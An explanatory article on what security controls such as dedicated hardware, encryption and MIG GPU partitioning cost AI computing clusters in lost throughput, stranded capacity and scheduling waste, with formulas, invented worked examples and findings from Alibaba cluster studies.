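# What security controls cost in AI computing clusters: lost throughput, idle capacity and slower work

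## How a GPU cluster does useful work and how losses are counted

An AI computing cluster is a large group of computers that trains AI models or runs them for users. Most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once, and the biggest clusters hold more than a hundred thousand of them. Because the finished models are worth stealing, customers' data is often confidential, and the machines are expensive, operators add security controls such as separate hardware for separate customers, encryption, and limits on who may log in. Most of these controls reduce the amount of work the hardware or its staff can do. Published figures for the loss are hard to compare because researchers count different things.

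### The parts of a cluster

A large AI server typically holds eight GPUs, joined by very fast short links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Training a big model takes many servers at once. Each GPU processes its own portion of the data, and then all the GPUs pool their results in a collective operation before the next step begins. The most familiar collective operation is the all-reduce, which adds up the corrections to the model (the gradients) that each GPU has computed. Every GPU needs the sum, so one slow connection can hold up thousands of chips. Traffic between machines inside the building is called east-west traffic. Much of it uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the operating system.

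*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared cluster of 155,410 GPUs that serves 81 departments of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Each access switch connects 32 to 64 servers, which hold 256 to 512 GPUs. In a benchmark, the all-reduce got 27% more bandwidth when all of a job's GPUs were under the same switch than when they were spread across several. A security rule about where a job may run can therefore also change how fast it runs.

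A scheduler assigns each job to machines that can supply the GPUs, CPUs and memory it requests. Slurm and Kubernetes are the usual schedulers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a map of the whole arrangement, numbered SP 800-239. In it, Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, sort an AI data centre into four zones:

- The computing zone contains the GPUs, the links between them and the software that runs on them.
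- The data storage zone holds training data, saved models and the many intermediate copies (checkpoints) that a long training run writes out.
- The access zone connects the cluster to the outside. Users and administrators log in here, data comes and goes, and a gateway passes customers' requests to the right model.
- The management zone contains the scheduler, the identity system, the logs and the security monitoring.

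The draft dates from July 2026 and does not cover the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain or the staff. The zones are useful for counting losses because a check in the access zone usually applies to a request once, while a control in the computing zone may act on every step of a training run that lasts for months.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

The most closely guarded asset is usually a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions, for a tiny fraction of what the training cost. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes, which makes them awkward to smuggle out. Research ideas are much smaller, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a valuable technique may sit in code, in documents and in researchers' heads,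 and can leak through a conversation. Operators also have to protect customers' prompts and datasets, and the machines themselves. An attacker who alters a server's firmware, the low-level software that starts it up, can keep control even after someone reinstalls the operating system.

Attackers may be outsiders or tenants, meaning customers, teams or projects whose work the operator must keep apart on the same cluster. Staff can also steal or sabotage, and Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders because the agents act on their own. Guo and Tomlinson also describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which customers, model owners and data-centre operators each need protection from the other two. This is one reason losses add up, because giving two tenants separate servers does not stop a dishonest administrator who can log in to both.

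The usual standard for how much protection is enough comes from the research organisation RAND (2024), which defined five security levels for model weights by the strongest attacker that each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers who make a moderate effort or pick no particular target, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and SL5 most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it, and an operator's choice of level largely determines which controls it needs. RAND warned that SL4 calls for "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the lower levels, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A first revision of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*,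 appeared in 2026. The same year, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to research ideas.

### Useful work as a product

Useful work here means the training steps completed, or the tokens (fragments of words) served, that someone wanted. A GPU that is merely switched on does none, and neither does one that a job has reserved and left idle. A simple product captures most of what security does to it:

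**useful work = installed GPUs × share that can be allocated × share of time available × speed relative to an unprotected run**

The answer comes out in GPUs' worth of unprotected work. A control's overhead is the share of useful work lost when the control is on, compared with the same hardware and workload with it off:

**overhead = 1 − (useful work with the control ÷ useful work without it)**

Take a cluster of 1,000 GPUs. The inputs in this worked example are invented, and only the arithmetic should be taken from it.

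| Factor | Without the controls | With them | Controls that mainly lower it | GPUs' worth of work lost if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that can be allocated | 0.95 | 0.87 | Dedicated hardware, fixed GPU partitions, limits on sharing a GPU, isolated network zones | 78 |
| Share of time available | 0.98 | 0.96 | Patching, wiping between tenants | 19 |
| Speed relative to an unprotected run | 1.00 | 0.94 | Confidential computing, network encryption, bandwidth caps, monitoring, memory protection | 56 |

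Confidential computing, in the last row, means running work in hardware-protected environments that the machine's operator cannot read or alter.

Without the controls, the cluster delivers 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 1.00 = 931 GPUs' worth of work. With them, it delivers 1,000 × 0.87 × 0.96 × 0.94 = 785, an overhead of 146 GPUs, or 15.7%. The separate losses in the last column add up to slightly more, 153, because encryption can't slow down work on a GPU that no job can use. Adding percentages makes little difference when the overheads are small, but it overstates the total when several are large.

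The example also shows why a benchmark of a single job can mislead. Timing one training run with encryption on and off would reveal only the 6% slowdown. The biggest loss in the table comes from stranded capacity, which means functioning GPUs that sit idle because the scheduler cannot assign them to the jobs in the queue. Measuring that loss requires data from the whole cluster.

Some losses do not appear in the product. If 200 researchers each lose half an hour a day to approvals and extra logins, the total is 100 hours a day, or the work of about twelve people, even though every GPU runs at full speed. Controls can also cause delays. RAND's benchmark for SL5 bars staff from connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault in production, so some outages will last longer. Some controls also remove features, such as a cache that reuses work across customers'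 similar prompts.

Nobody has good numbers for most of these losses. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to hurt productivity and collaboration, and their estimates of the costs varied widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting research ideas to cause more strain than protecting model weights, because people share ideas in conversations and documents, and guarding those means restricting how people work every day.

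### Two ways to misread an overhead figure

Some researchers report how much longer a job takes with a control on. Others report how much throughput falls. These are different numbers. If a job takes 13% longer, the cluster completes 1 ÷ 1.13 = 88.5% as much work per hour, so it has lost 11.5% of its throughput. In general:

- A run that takes a fraction *x* longer loses *x* ÷ (1 + *x*) of its throughput.
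- A throughput loss of *y* makes the run *y* ÷ (1 − *y*) longer.

At a few per cent, the increase in run time and the loss of throughput are nearly equal, but a job that takes 100% longer has lost only 50% of its throughput. The product above needs the throughput figure. The increase in run time is better for working out how many more GPUs to buy. A cluster that works at 88.5% of its old speed needs 13% more GPUs to make up the loss, and slightly more in practice, because large jobs do not speed up in full proportion to the GPUs added.

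The other mistake is to assume that slowing a component always slows the job. Consider another invented example, in which the GPUs calculate for 100 milliseconds in each training step and exchange data for 60, with the exchange running entirely in the background. If encryption makes the exchange take 50% longer, it rises to 90 milliseconds, but the step still takes 100 and throughput is unchanged. If the exchange took 90 milliseconds to begin with, the same encryption would raise it to 135, the GPUs would have to wait, and throughput would fall by 26%. An overhead figure is therefore of little use unless the workload is also given.

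Some idle hardware is still needed, though. Alibaba's departments hold GPUs in reserve for daily peaks, breakdowns and special events, and Li and colleagues found that this standby capacity was largest around midnight. A control that slows those GPUs by 10% probably causes no loss at midnight, but at the daytime peak it may force a department to reserve more machines. The slowdown can also make each customer wait longer for an answer, even on a server with plenty of unused capacity.

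### How much goes to waste without extra security

Clusters lose much of their capacity before anyone adds security controls. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) cites GPU utilisation of 25 to 50% in production clusters. The range comes from a survey article, *On Efficiency, Fairness and Security in AI Accelerator Resource Sharing* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which attributes it to data released by Alibaba, SenseTime and Microsoft.

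The range is dated because Huang and colleagues reviewed work published from 2016 to 2024, when public records described far smaller clusters. An earlier Alibaba trace, which Weng, Xiao and colleagues analysed in *MLaaS in the Wild*, covered two months and a little over 6,000 GPUs. The measure is also generous. Huang and colleagues define GPU utilisation as the share of time a GPU is active, so a chip that runs one small program all day scores 100%. A stricter measure is how busy the GPU's compute units are. On that measure, Li and colleagues found a median of only 6% for online inference (answering live requests) on Alibaba's current cluster.

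Allocation figures look much better. On the same cluster, high-priority jobs claimed 68% of the GPUs, and cheaper jobs that the scheduler may interrupt brought the total to 93%. But a claimed GPU is not always doing useful work. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the activity of 756 university GPUs every second for 31 days. In jobs of two hours or more, the GPUs were active for 61% of the time that jobs held them. For another 15%, a program was loaded but doing almost nothing. For the remaining 24%, no program was loaded, in some cases because the job was still downloading a model.

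Zhang and Liao examined about 40 million job records in the trace that Alibaba released from its 155,410-GPU cluster. The scheduler had already placed these jobs on machines with enough GPUs, but in 52.7% of the records the job never became ready, meaning it never finished loading its software and could not start computing. They call this ineffective occupancy.

The 52.7% is a share of records, and a job that asked for one GPU for a few minutes has the same weight as one that ran on hundreds for a week, so the figure doesn't mean that Alibaba wastes half its GPUs. Batch jobs with no user waiting (offline inference) made up about 80% of the records, and only 42.4% of them became ready, compared with 91.6% of training jobs. Nearly all of Alibaba's offline inference runs at low priority, so the scheduler may have evicted some of these jobs before they became ready.

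The two studies of this cluster also give very different impressions of how full it was. Zhang and Liao put the GPU-hours that jobs demanded at about 43% of supply, while Li and colleagues report 93% allocation. A gap that wide must come from what each team counted, which is a good reason to check how any utilisation figure is defined before relying on it.

In principle, waste of this kind doesn't affect a control's overhead, which is a ratio of throughput with and without the control. If GPUs do useful work 40% of the time with or without encryption, the 40% cancels out of the ratio. Waste does affect the overhead if the control changes how much of it there is, for instance by splitting a pool of spare machines into pools too small for the jobs in the queue.

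Operators could also recover capacity by reducing this waste. In a simulated replay of the Alibaba records, Zhang and Liao changed only the order in which the scheduler admitted jobs, favouring those likely to become ready. The share of the cluster's GPUs held by jobs that never started fell from 43.6% to 27.2%. That gain is larger than all the capacity lost to security controls in the worked example above, but it depends on the cluster being crowded. When jobs requested exactly as many GPUs as the cluster had, the improvement shrank to 2.4 percentage points.

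## Dedicated hardware for each tenant

The simplest way to keep tenants apart is to give them different machines. Under single-tenancy, an operator reserves a GPU, a server, a rack or a whole cluster for one tenant at a time. Jobs run at full speed, because this control adds no encryption or inspection. The loss comes from idle hardware, since one tenant's spare GPUs cannot run another tenant's queued jobs.

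### What separate hardware protects

Red Hat, which sells software for running shared clusters, divides GPU isolation into four layers: who owns each GPU, how GPUs exchange data, how the scheduler assigns them, and how virtualisation software presents them to a workload. Reserving a GPU for one tenant settles only who owns it. The server can pass the whole chip through to that tenant's virtual machine, and a hardware unit called the IOMMU then stops the chip from reading any other virtual machine's memory. But GPUs in the same server usually share an interconnect such as NVLink, and two tenants' GPUs may be able to exchange data over it unless the operator partitions it. Tenants who run containers on one operating system also share a GPU driver, so an upgrade that one tenant needs can break another's software.

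Reserving a larger unit ends more of this sharing:

| Unit reserved for one tenant | Sharing that ends | Sharing that remains |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | The chip's compute units and memory | The server's interconnect, processors and often its driver |
| Server | The operating system, drivers and links inside the server | The network, storage and scheduler |
| Rack | Any fast links that join the rack's servers | The wider network, storage and scheduler |
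| Cluster | The network between servers, and the scheduler if the tenant has its own | Administrators, suppliers and the building |

None of the four stops a dishonest administrator. Firmware that a previous tenant altered may also remain on the machine unless the operator cleans it before passing the machine on.

Dedicated servers can also make jobs faster, because no other tenant competes for the processors. Alibaba runs CPU-only jobs on its GPU servers to use up spare cores. Li and colleagues found that where those jobs used more cores than the GPU jobs did, the GPUs' compute units were about 10% less busy at the median during training. Faster jobs may therefore offset some of the capacity that single-tenancy leaves idle.

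### Why ten small pools need more GPUs than one large one

Suppose each of *N* tenants needs *m* GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of *s*. To have enough GPUs most of the time, a tenant needs a reserve on top of the average, usually sized as a multiple *z* of the standard deviation. If demand follows a bell curve, *z* = 2 leaves a tenant short about 2.3% of the time.

With separate pools, every tenant keeps its own reserve. In a shared pool, one tenant's peak often coincides with another's lull, so the operator can hold less. When the tenants' demands are independent, their variances add up, which makes the variance of the total *Ns*² and its standard deviation *s*√*N*. The two arrangements therefore need:

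**separate pools = N(m + zs)**

**one shared pool = Nm + zs√N**

Ten tenants with *m* = 100, *s* = 30 and *z* = 2 would need 10 × (100 + 60) = 1,600 GPUs in separate pools, but only 1,000 + 60 × √10, or about 1,190, in a shared pool. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other worked examples here.) Separation therefore requires 34% more GPUs for roughly the same work, so each installed GPU does about 26% less useful work.

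Splitting the pool also makes shortages more common. The shared pool runs short 2.3% of the time, but with ten separate pools, at least one tenant is short about 21% of the time, often while other tenants have idle GPUs.

This calculation probably overstates the loss for most operators, because tenants' demands tend to rise and fall together. Alibaba's departments, for example, request far more GPUs during the day than late at night. If the demands of every pair of tenants have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand becomes *Ns*²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the shared pool in the example needs about 1,445 GPUs, and separate pools need only 11% more. At a correlation of 1, all tenants peak together and sharing saves no GPUs. An operator can estimate the correlation from its own logs, and should do so before relying on a general figure for the capacity lost to single-tenancy.

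Single-tenancy also wastes little capacity when demand is steady. If *s* falls from 30 to 5, separate pools need 1,100 GPUs, about 7% more than the 1,032 a shared pool needs. At the extreme, a developer that fills a whole cluster with one training run for months wastes almost none while the run lasts. Such runs already tend to have their own hardware. Li and colleagues' trace excludes the pre-training of the largest foundation models because it typically happens on dedicated clusters.

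A cluster dedicated to one tenant can sit idle between training runs. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that a single tenant used to develop language models. Jobs rarely queued, but usage swung between pre-training peaks and idle periods. The paper suggests filling the idle periods with other tenants' lighter work, such as inference or data generation, under controlled conditions.

The formula assumes that demand follows a bell curve, but real demand includes rare, very large jobs. The largest generative-AI job in the Alibaba trace used more than 2,000 GPUs at once, too many for any pool sized for an ordinary department. The formula also assumes that work can't wait. A team that runs only training jobs might accept a smaller reserve and a longer queue, in which case the loss from separation is delay.

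*DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a university cluster whose 219 GPUs were split among 12 groups, each with a fixed monthly quota. Over one week, the GPUs' compute units were busy 19.8% of the time on average, yet jobs were queueing. Groups used up their quotas in a burst of submissions, then left their GPUs idle until the next burst. Short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes and typically ran for less than 30.

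The scheduler also contributed. It took jobs strictly in order of arrival, so short ones got stuck behind long ones, and it gave every job whole GPUs even if the job barely used them. The 19.8% is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of division alone. The groups' quotas were also administrative rather than physical, although GPUs reserved for one group sit idle in the same way when that group doesn't use them.

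A cloud provider's surcharge for dedicated machines should give a rough market measure of these losses, since the provider has to recover the cost of idle hardware. The surcharge would also include the provider's profit margin, so it would not equal the value of the lost capacity. Alibaba charges its departments more for guaranteed GPUs than for interruptible ones, but both kinds of job run on the same shared cluster, so the difference is a charge for priority, not for dedicated hardware.

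### Rounding up to whole servers and racks

A tenant that must take whole servers usually gets more GPUs than it needs. If servers hold eight GPUs and every surplus from zero to seven is equally likely, the average surplus is 3.5 GPUs per tenant. That is less than 4% of what a tenant needs if it needs 100 GPUs, but a tenant that needs three leaves five of its eight idle.

Rounding up to whole servers therefore wastes the most capacity when the operator isolates small units, such as single jobs. In a sample of about two million of Alibaba's job records, Zhang and Liao found that the median request was for one GPU and that 90% were for two or fewer. Giving each of these small jobs its own server would leave at least three-quarters of the GPUs idle. Far fewer would sit idle if each department had its own servers, because its small jobs could share them.

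Allocating hardware by the rack means rounding up to much larger units. NVIDIA's NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs in one rack with NVLink, and an operator that doesn't want tenants to share those links may have to allocate whole racks. Each tenant in the example above needs 160 GPUs, which is exactly 20 servers but takes three racks, or 216 GPUs, leaving 56 surplus. Ten tenants then need 2,160 GPUs, while a shared pool of 1,190 rounds up to 17 racks, or 1,224 GPUs. Separating the tenants therefore takes 76% more hardware than sharing, compared with 34% more when allocating by the server.

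A tenant with only two racks would have 144 GPUs and would run short of them about 7% of the time, instead of 2.3%.

A tenant may also have to round up more than once. Li and colleagues report that over 99% of jobs on Alibaba's cluster specify an exact GPU model, so a tenant that needs three models would have to round up three times.

### Free GPUs that no job can use

Even a cluster with no tenant boundaries leaves some GPUs idle because of fragmentation, which means that free GPUs are spread across servers in groups too small for a waiting job. *COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) gives an example in which three servers have 3, 5 and 2 free GPUs. A training job needs two groups of four, and each group has to fit inside one server so that its GPUs can use the fast links there. Ten GPUs are free and the job needs only eight, but only one server has room for a group of four, so the job waits.

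Earlier research concentrated on the fractions of a GPU left unused when several small jobs share it. Li and colleagues found that these fractions are now negligible at Alibaba because its departments rarely share GPUs. Most failures to place a job there happen because free whole GPUs are scattered across part-filled servers, because a server has free GPUs but no free CPU cores, or because the free GPUs are under different network switches.

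The share of idle GPUs that the scheduler could not allocate depended on what the job requested. It was 5% for a request of 1 GPU and 8 CPU cores, and 28% for a request of 8 GPUs and 128 CPU cores. That 28% was about 9,000 GPUs, or around 6% of the fleet.

Network requirements can restrict job placement even more. Li and colleagues counted how many 128-GPU jobs the cluster could have accepted. With NVIDIA's H20 chips, it had room for 32 such jobs if their GPUs could be anywhere, and for 17 if each job had to stay under a single switch. With the A100, an older and scarcer chip in that cluster, it had room for 8 jobs without the single-switch requirement and none with it.

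Packing jobs more tightly onto servers recovers part of this loss. Alibaba regularly moves running jobs off part-filled servers to free up whole ones. In a replay of two months of records, its method cut the number of part-filled servers by 20.2%, even though departments had marked 40% of tasks as too important to move. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler from the Chinese company ZTE that fills part-filled servers before it uses empty ones. On a cluster of 8,000 GPUs, the share of part-filled servers fell from 8.5% to below 1%, and the share of GPUs allocated to jobs rose by a median of 4.6%.

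COMPASS-ABS, Zhou and Wu's own scheduler, rearranges jobs every time one starts or finishes. It works as follows:

1. It divides eight-GPU servers into slots of two, four or eight GPUs and gives each group the smallest slot that fits. A group that needs three GPUs gets a slot of four.
2. It moves one-GPU jobs into any gaps, such as the fourth GPU in that slot.
3. After each arrival or departure, it empties the least-full servers into fuller ones.

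Moving a job means saving its state, stopping it and restarting it elsewhere, which took about 8 seconds on Zhou and Wu's machines. They prove that the method never leaves more than two servers partly filled if there are enough one-GPU jobs to fill the gaps. There were enough of these jobs for the whole day in 86% of their replays of one production trace and in all their replays of another.

Zhou and Wu compared their scheduler with six others on the share of GPUs in use while jobs were waiting. In replays of two production traces, their scheduler beat the best of the six by at least 0.7% on one trace and 2% on the other. The gain was 16% on a physical cluster of 32 GPUs running an artificial mix of jobs. The production traces are the better guide to a large operator's savings, and the average gain on them is small.

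Some periods were worse than the averages suggest. During one 90-minute stretch of a replay, most of the blocked jobs needed more than 30 completely empty servers. The rival schedulers had only 20 to 30 empty servers, and left 10 to 20% of the GPUs unused throughout while jobs waited. With COMPASS-ABS, jobs were blocked for about 10 minutes in total. All these tests ran training jobs on eight-GPU servers. Zhou and Wu also extend the proof to 72-GPU racks, but have not tested the method on them.

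### How much of the stranding comes from security

Alibaba's departments belong to one company and share a cluster, so security boundaries can explain little of the stranding that Li and colleagues measured. An operator that finds idle GPUs on a divided cluster therefore can't assume that the security boundary caused all of them.

Zhou and Wu's method suggests a way to separate the causes. They take the jobs running at a given moment and calculate the best possible packing, which shows how much fragmentation no scheduler could have avoided. They attribute the rest to the scheduler. To find the cost of a boundary, an operator can do the calculation twice, once with tenants mixed and once with each tenant confined to its own servers:

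**loss from the boundary = fewest servers with tenants apart − fewest servers with tenants mixed**

**loss from the scheduler = servers actually in use − fewest servers with tenants apart**

Suppose tenant A runs three jobs and tenant B runs five, each job using four GPUs on eight-GPU servers. Together, the eight jobs fill four servers. If the tenants can't share servers, A needs two and B needs three, so separating them takes one extra server. If the scheduler spreads A's jobs over three servers, the cluster uses six, but the sixth is due to job placement rather than the separation.

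This comparison covers only servers that are running something. The empty servers that each tenant holds in reserve are a separate loss, which the pooling formula can be used to calculate. Servers held by jobs that never start, which Zhang and Liao found in large numbers at Alibaba, should not be counted in either.

Boundaries between tenants also make scheduling harder. COMPASS-ABS limits part-filled servers to two in each pool it manages, so a cluster split into ten pools could have twenty. Zeng and colleagues saw a related effect, with smaller clusters having a higher share of part-filled servers. COMPASS-ABS also depends on placing one-GPU jobs in the gaps beside larger ones. If each server belongs to a single tenant, only that tenant's small jobs can fill its gaps, and a tenant that runs only large jobs may not have any.

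### Putting idle hardware back to work

An operator can reduce this waste by lending a tenant's idle GPUs to others. Zeng and colleagues' scheduler lets the operator choose between isolated quotas, which only their owner may use, and shared quotas, which others can borrow. When the owner wants the GPUs back, the scheduler stops the borrower's jobs.

Wang and colleagues designed a way to decide when lent GPUs should go back to their owners. Their scheduler scores each tenant by dividing the number of guaranteed GPUs it holds by its quota or its current demand, whichever is smaller, and tenants with the lowest scores get GPUs back soonest. A tenant with a quota of 20 that wants 10 GPUs and has 5 scores 0.5. In simulation, the system raised average GPU utilisation to 70.6%, but it also ran several jobs on the same GPU, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of lending. On a 16-GPU test cluster,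 tenants with guarantees got the service they were promised 93% of the time, so lending left the owners slightly worse off.

Alibaba lends GPUs on a much larger scale. A department can put a service on standby, usually overnight, and receive a rebate. Interruptible jobs use about 90% of the GPU-hours this releases. When the department wants its GPUs back, the borrowing job has up to 60 seconds to save its work and exit, and takes 13 seconds on average. The cluster reaches its 93% allocation through this lending and other interruptible work.

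This speed depends on the tenants trusting one another. Alibaba saves restart time by leaving the sleeping service's container on the server while the borrower's job runs beside it. That is reasonable between departments of one company, but it would not suit customers who need single-tenancy, because the lender and borrower would be sharing a server.

Lending across a trust boundary means clearing the lender's software off the machine, cleaning it, and cleaning it again before it goes back. If the hardware is idle for a period *L* and each cleaning takes *c*, the borrower gets:

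**share of idle time recovered = 1 − 2c ÷ L**

If cleaning takes 30 minutes before and after each loan, an eight-hour night yields seven hours of work, or 87.5%, and a one-hour lull yields none. The owner has to wait for the second cleaning before using its machines again, so it must either predict its own demand or keep some machines back. Lending between trust groups therefore suits long, regular gaps such as nights and weekends, but helps little with the sudden bursts that Wang and colleagues recorded.

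Inside a single trust group, an operator can fill even short gaps with interruptible jobs. Stopping a job wastes the work it has done since it last saved its progress. A job on 16 GPUs that saved 30 minutes ago would lose 8 GPU-hours. Alibaba's scheduler stops the jobs that would lose the least work, and tries to keep interruptible jobs on servers with few past evictions. Li and colleagues found that these measures cut the completion time of interruptible jobs by 24%, compared with a version that lacked them and stopped jobs at random. Filling gaps this way requires enough suitable work. A group that only runs a daytime chatbot has nothing to run on its GPUs at night, while Alibaba has a large stock of offline inference that can run whenever there is room.

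Operators can also draw fewer boundaries. If *K* equal groups share the *N* tenants between them, and demands are independent, the total requirement is *Nm* + *zs*√(*NK*). For the ten tenants in the example:

| Arrangement | GPUs needed if demands are independent | GPUs needed at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One group of ten | 1,190 | 1,445 |
| Two groups of five | 1,268 | 1,465 |
| Five groups of two | 1,424 | 1,520 |
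| Ten separate tenants | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Two groups of five save more than 80% of what full pooling would save, in every column. An operator can therefore keep one important boundary, such as the one between outside customers and its own researchers, and lose less than 20% of the savings. Dividing the cluster into many small pools loses much more, and a separate enclave for model weights adds another pool.

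A breach reaches more tenants in a larger group. In a group of five, each member is exposed to four others, so the members must be tenants that can reasonably trust each other. Among those tenants, the operator should combine ones whose busy periods differ. A daytime chatbot and a batch workload that can run overnight make a better pair than two chatbots with customers in the same time zone.

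## Partitioning one GPU in hardware

Under single-tenancy, a job that needs only a seventh of a GPU still occupies a whole one. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature of NVIDIA's data-centre chips since 2020, lets an operator divide one GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own compute units and memory, and assign them to different tenants. Small jobs then need far less hardware than if each had a whole GPU. MIG still wastes more capacity than unrestricted sharing would, because instances come in fixed sizes and each size fits only in certain places on the chip.

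### Slices, profiles and positions

MIG splits a GPU's compute units into seven compute slices and its memory into eight memory slices. Each memory slice comes with about an eighth of the memory bandwidth and of the L2 cache, a fast store that the whole chip normally shares. Operators can combine slices only in the ways listed in NVIDIA's *Concepts*, a chapter of the MIG user guide. Each allowed combination is called a profile, and its name states its compute slices and its memory, so a 3g.40gb instance has three compute slices and 40 GB of memory.

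Each profile can start only at certain positions, which NVIDIA numbers from 0 to 7 by memory slice. Zambianco, Fasol and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025), in *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds*, list them for the 80 GB version of the A100:

| Profile | Compute slices | Memory slices | Allowed starting positions | Most that fit on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.10gb | 1 | 1 | 0 to 6 | 7 |
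| 1g.20gb | 1 | 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| 2g.20gb | 2 | 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 3 |
| 3g.40gb | 3 | 4 | 0, 4 | 2 |
| 4g.40gb | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 7g.80gb | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

An instance's compute slices start at the same position as its memory slices. The GPU has only seven compute slices, so an instance that starts at position 4 can have at most three, and a 4g.40gb instance, which needs four, fits only at position 0.

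Setting up a partitioned GPU takes four steps:

1. The operator switches on MIG mode for that GPU.
2. The operator picks one or more profiles, and the driver puts each at an allowed position.
3. The operator creates a "compute instance" inside each partition, without which no program can run there.
4. The scheduler assigns the partition to a tenant's container or virtual machine.

Each instance has its own compute units, memory controllers and part of the L2 cache. An error in one instance doesn't stop programs in the others, as it can under the Multi-Process Service (MPS), NVIDIA's software method for sharing a GPU. The instances still share the chip's connection to the server's main processor, and tenants in containers also share the GPU driver.

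*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) tested how well this separation protects a job's speed. The researchers split an A100 into two 3g instances, ran the same image-recognition model in both, and raised the load on one while checking whether the other still answered on time. A medium-sized model almost never missed its deadline. A larger model missed some deadlines at high loads, so the separation isn't complete.

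Each of the two instances had only three-sevenths of the GPU's compute slices but could sustain 80 to 100% of the whole GPU's rate, depending on the model. These models processed one image at a time, which left much of an undivided A100 idle. MIG suits jobs like these best, and a model that keeps a whole GPU busy would slow down much more.

### Where slices go to waste

Some slices can stay unused even when a GPU has no room for another instance. Two 3g.40gb instances take all eight memory slices but only six of the seven compute slices, which leaves 14% of the compute idle. Seven 1g.10gb instances take all the compute but leave 10 GB of memory unused. A 4g.40gb instance and a 3g.40gb instance together use all the compute and memory.

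An operator who offers only the 3g size gets predictable placement but loses one compute slice on every full GPU. Offering the 4g size as well avoids that loss, but some requests then fail while plenty of memory is free, because every 4g.40gb needs position 0 on its GPU. Denneman (2026), in *MIG Partitioning, Placement Geometry, and Stranded Capacity*, started seven virtual machines with that profile on a server with seven empty H100s, and each went to a different GPU. Half of each GPU's memory was still free, but none of the GPUs could accept a second 4g.40gb.

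Turning on MIG also leaves part of the A100 unused, even when the GPU isn't divided. The chip has 108 streaming multiprocessors, the units that execute instructions. NVIDIA's *Getting Started with MIG* shows 14 in each of the seven compute slices, or 98 in all, so about 9% go unused when MIG is on. Consistent with this, Martín and colleagues found inference slightly slower on a full-size instance than on the same GPU with MIG off.

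A job that needs slightly more than one profile provides has to take the next larger one. On an 80 GB GPU, a job that needs two compute slices and 22 GB of memory doesn't fit in a 2g.20gb profile, so it gets a 3g.40gb. Two such jobs then fill a GPU that has enough compute and memory for three.

The largest jump is from four compute slices to seven, because no profile has five or six. *Flex-MIG* (Kim, Yeom and Kim, 2025) gives the example of a job that needs five compute slices and 25 GB on a 40 GB A100. The job has to take the whole chip, which wastes two compute slices and 15 GB. Jobs of this size may be common. When Zambianco and colleagues converted an Alibaba trace of GPU-sharing jobs into MIG profiles, 45% of the requests were for more than 57% of a GPU, and each of those needed a whole GPU.

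For one GPU, the two kinds of loss add up as follows:

**share of compute lost = (slices in no instance + slices in instances beyond what the jobs need) ÷ 7**

In a hypothetical example, two jobs each need two and a half of a GPU's seven compute slices. Each job gets a 3g instance, which has three slices, so half a slice is unused in each instance and the seventh slice is not assigned to any instance. The total loss is two of seven slices, or 29%. This reduces useful work only if other jobs are waiting that could have used those slices.

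A small instance in the wrong place can also block a large one. A single 1g.10gb at position 1 prevents a 4g.40gb from starting, even though six compute slices and seven memory slices are free. To avoid this, NVIDIA's driver places small instances in the order 6, 4, 5, 0, 1, 2, 3. But the fifth small instance still goes to position 1, and if the other four finish first, it continues to block a 4g.40gb because the driver never moves a running instance.

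### Measuring and avoiding bad placement

Zambianco and colleagues devised a score for this kind of fragmentation. For each profile that the GPU has enough free slices to hold, they check every allowed starting position. If other instances occupy some but not all of the slices the profile would need there, that position counts as blocked. Then:

**fragmentation score = sum of the profile's memory slices over every blocked position**

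A position adds nothing if its slices are all free or all taken. In one of the paper's examples, the blocked positions add 4 for the 1g.20gb profile, 4 for the 2g.20gb, 8 for the 3g.40gb and 4 for the 4g.40gb, for a total of 20.

Position matters so much because of the same rule. This example compares two GPUs that are empty except for one 1g.10gb instance each. It omits the 7g.80gb profile because that profile needs all eight memory slices and only seven are free.

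| Profile | Score with the instance at position 1 | Score with the instance at position 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1g.10gb | 0 | 0 |
| 1g.20gb | 2 | 2 |
| 2g.20gb | 2 | 0 |
| 3g.40gb | 4 | 4 |
| 4g.40gb | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 6 |

Their scheduler uses the score to choose a GPU for each new request. For every GPU with room, it calculates how much the score would rise if the request took the first free position in the driver's order, then picks the GPU with the smallest rise. It has no information about how long a job will last and never moves a job after placing it. If no GPU has a suitable position, it rejects the request.

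In simulations of 100 GPUs with an even mix of profiles, this scheduler accepted nearly every request at all load levels, and four other methods accepted fewer. Zambianco and colleagues then replayed 7,064 arrivals from the Alibaba trace on 2,500 simulated GPUs. Their scheduler again accepted the most jobs under heavy load, although its acceptance rate fell as demand approached the cluster's capacity. They present the comparison in charts without stating the margins, so it is better evidence for how the methods rank than for how much capacity an operator would recover.

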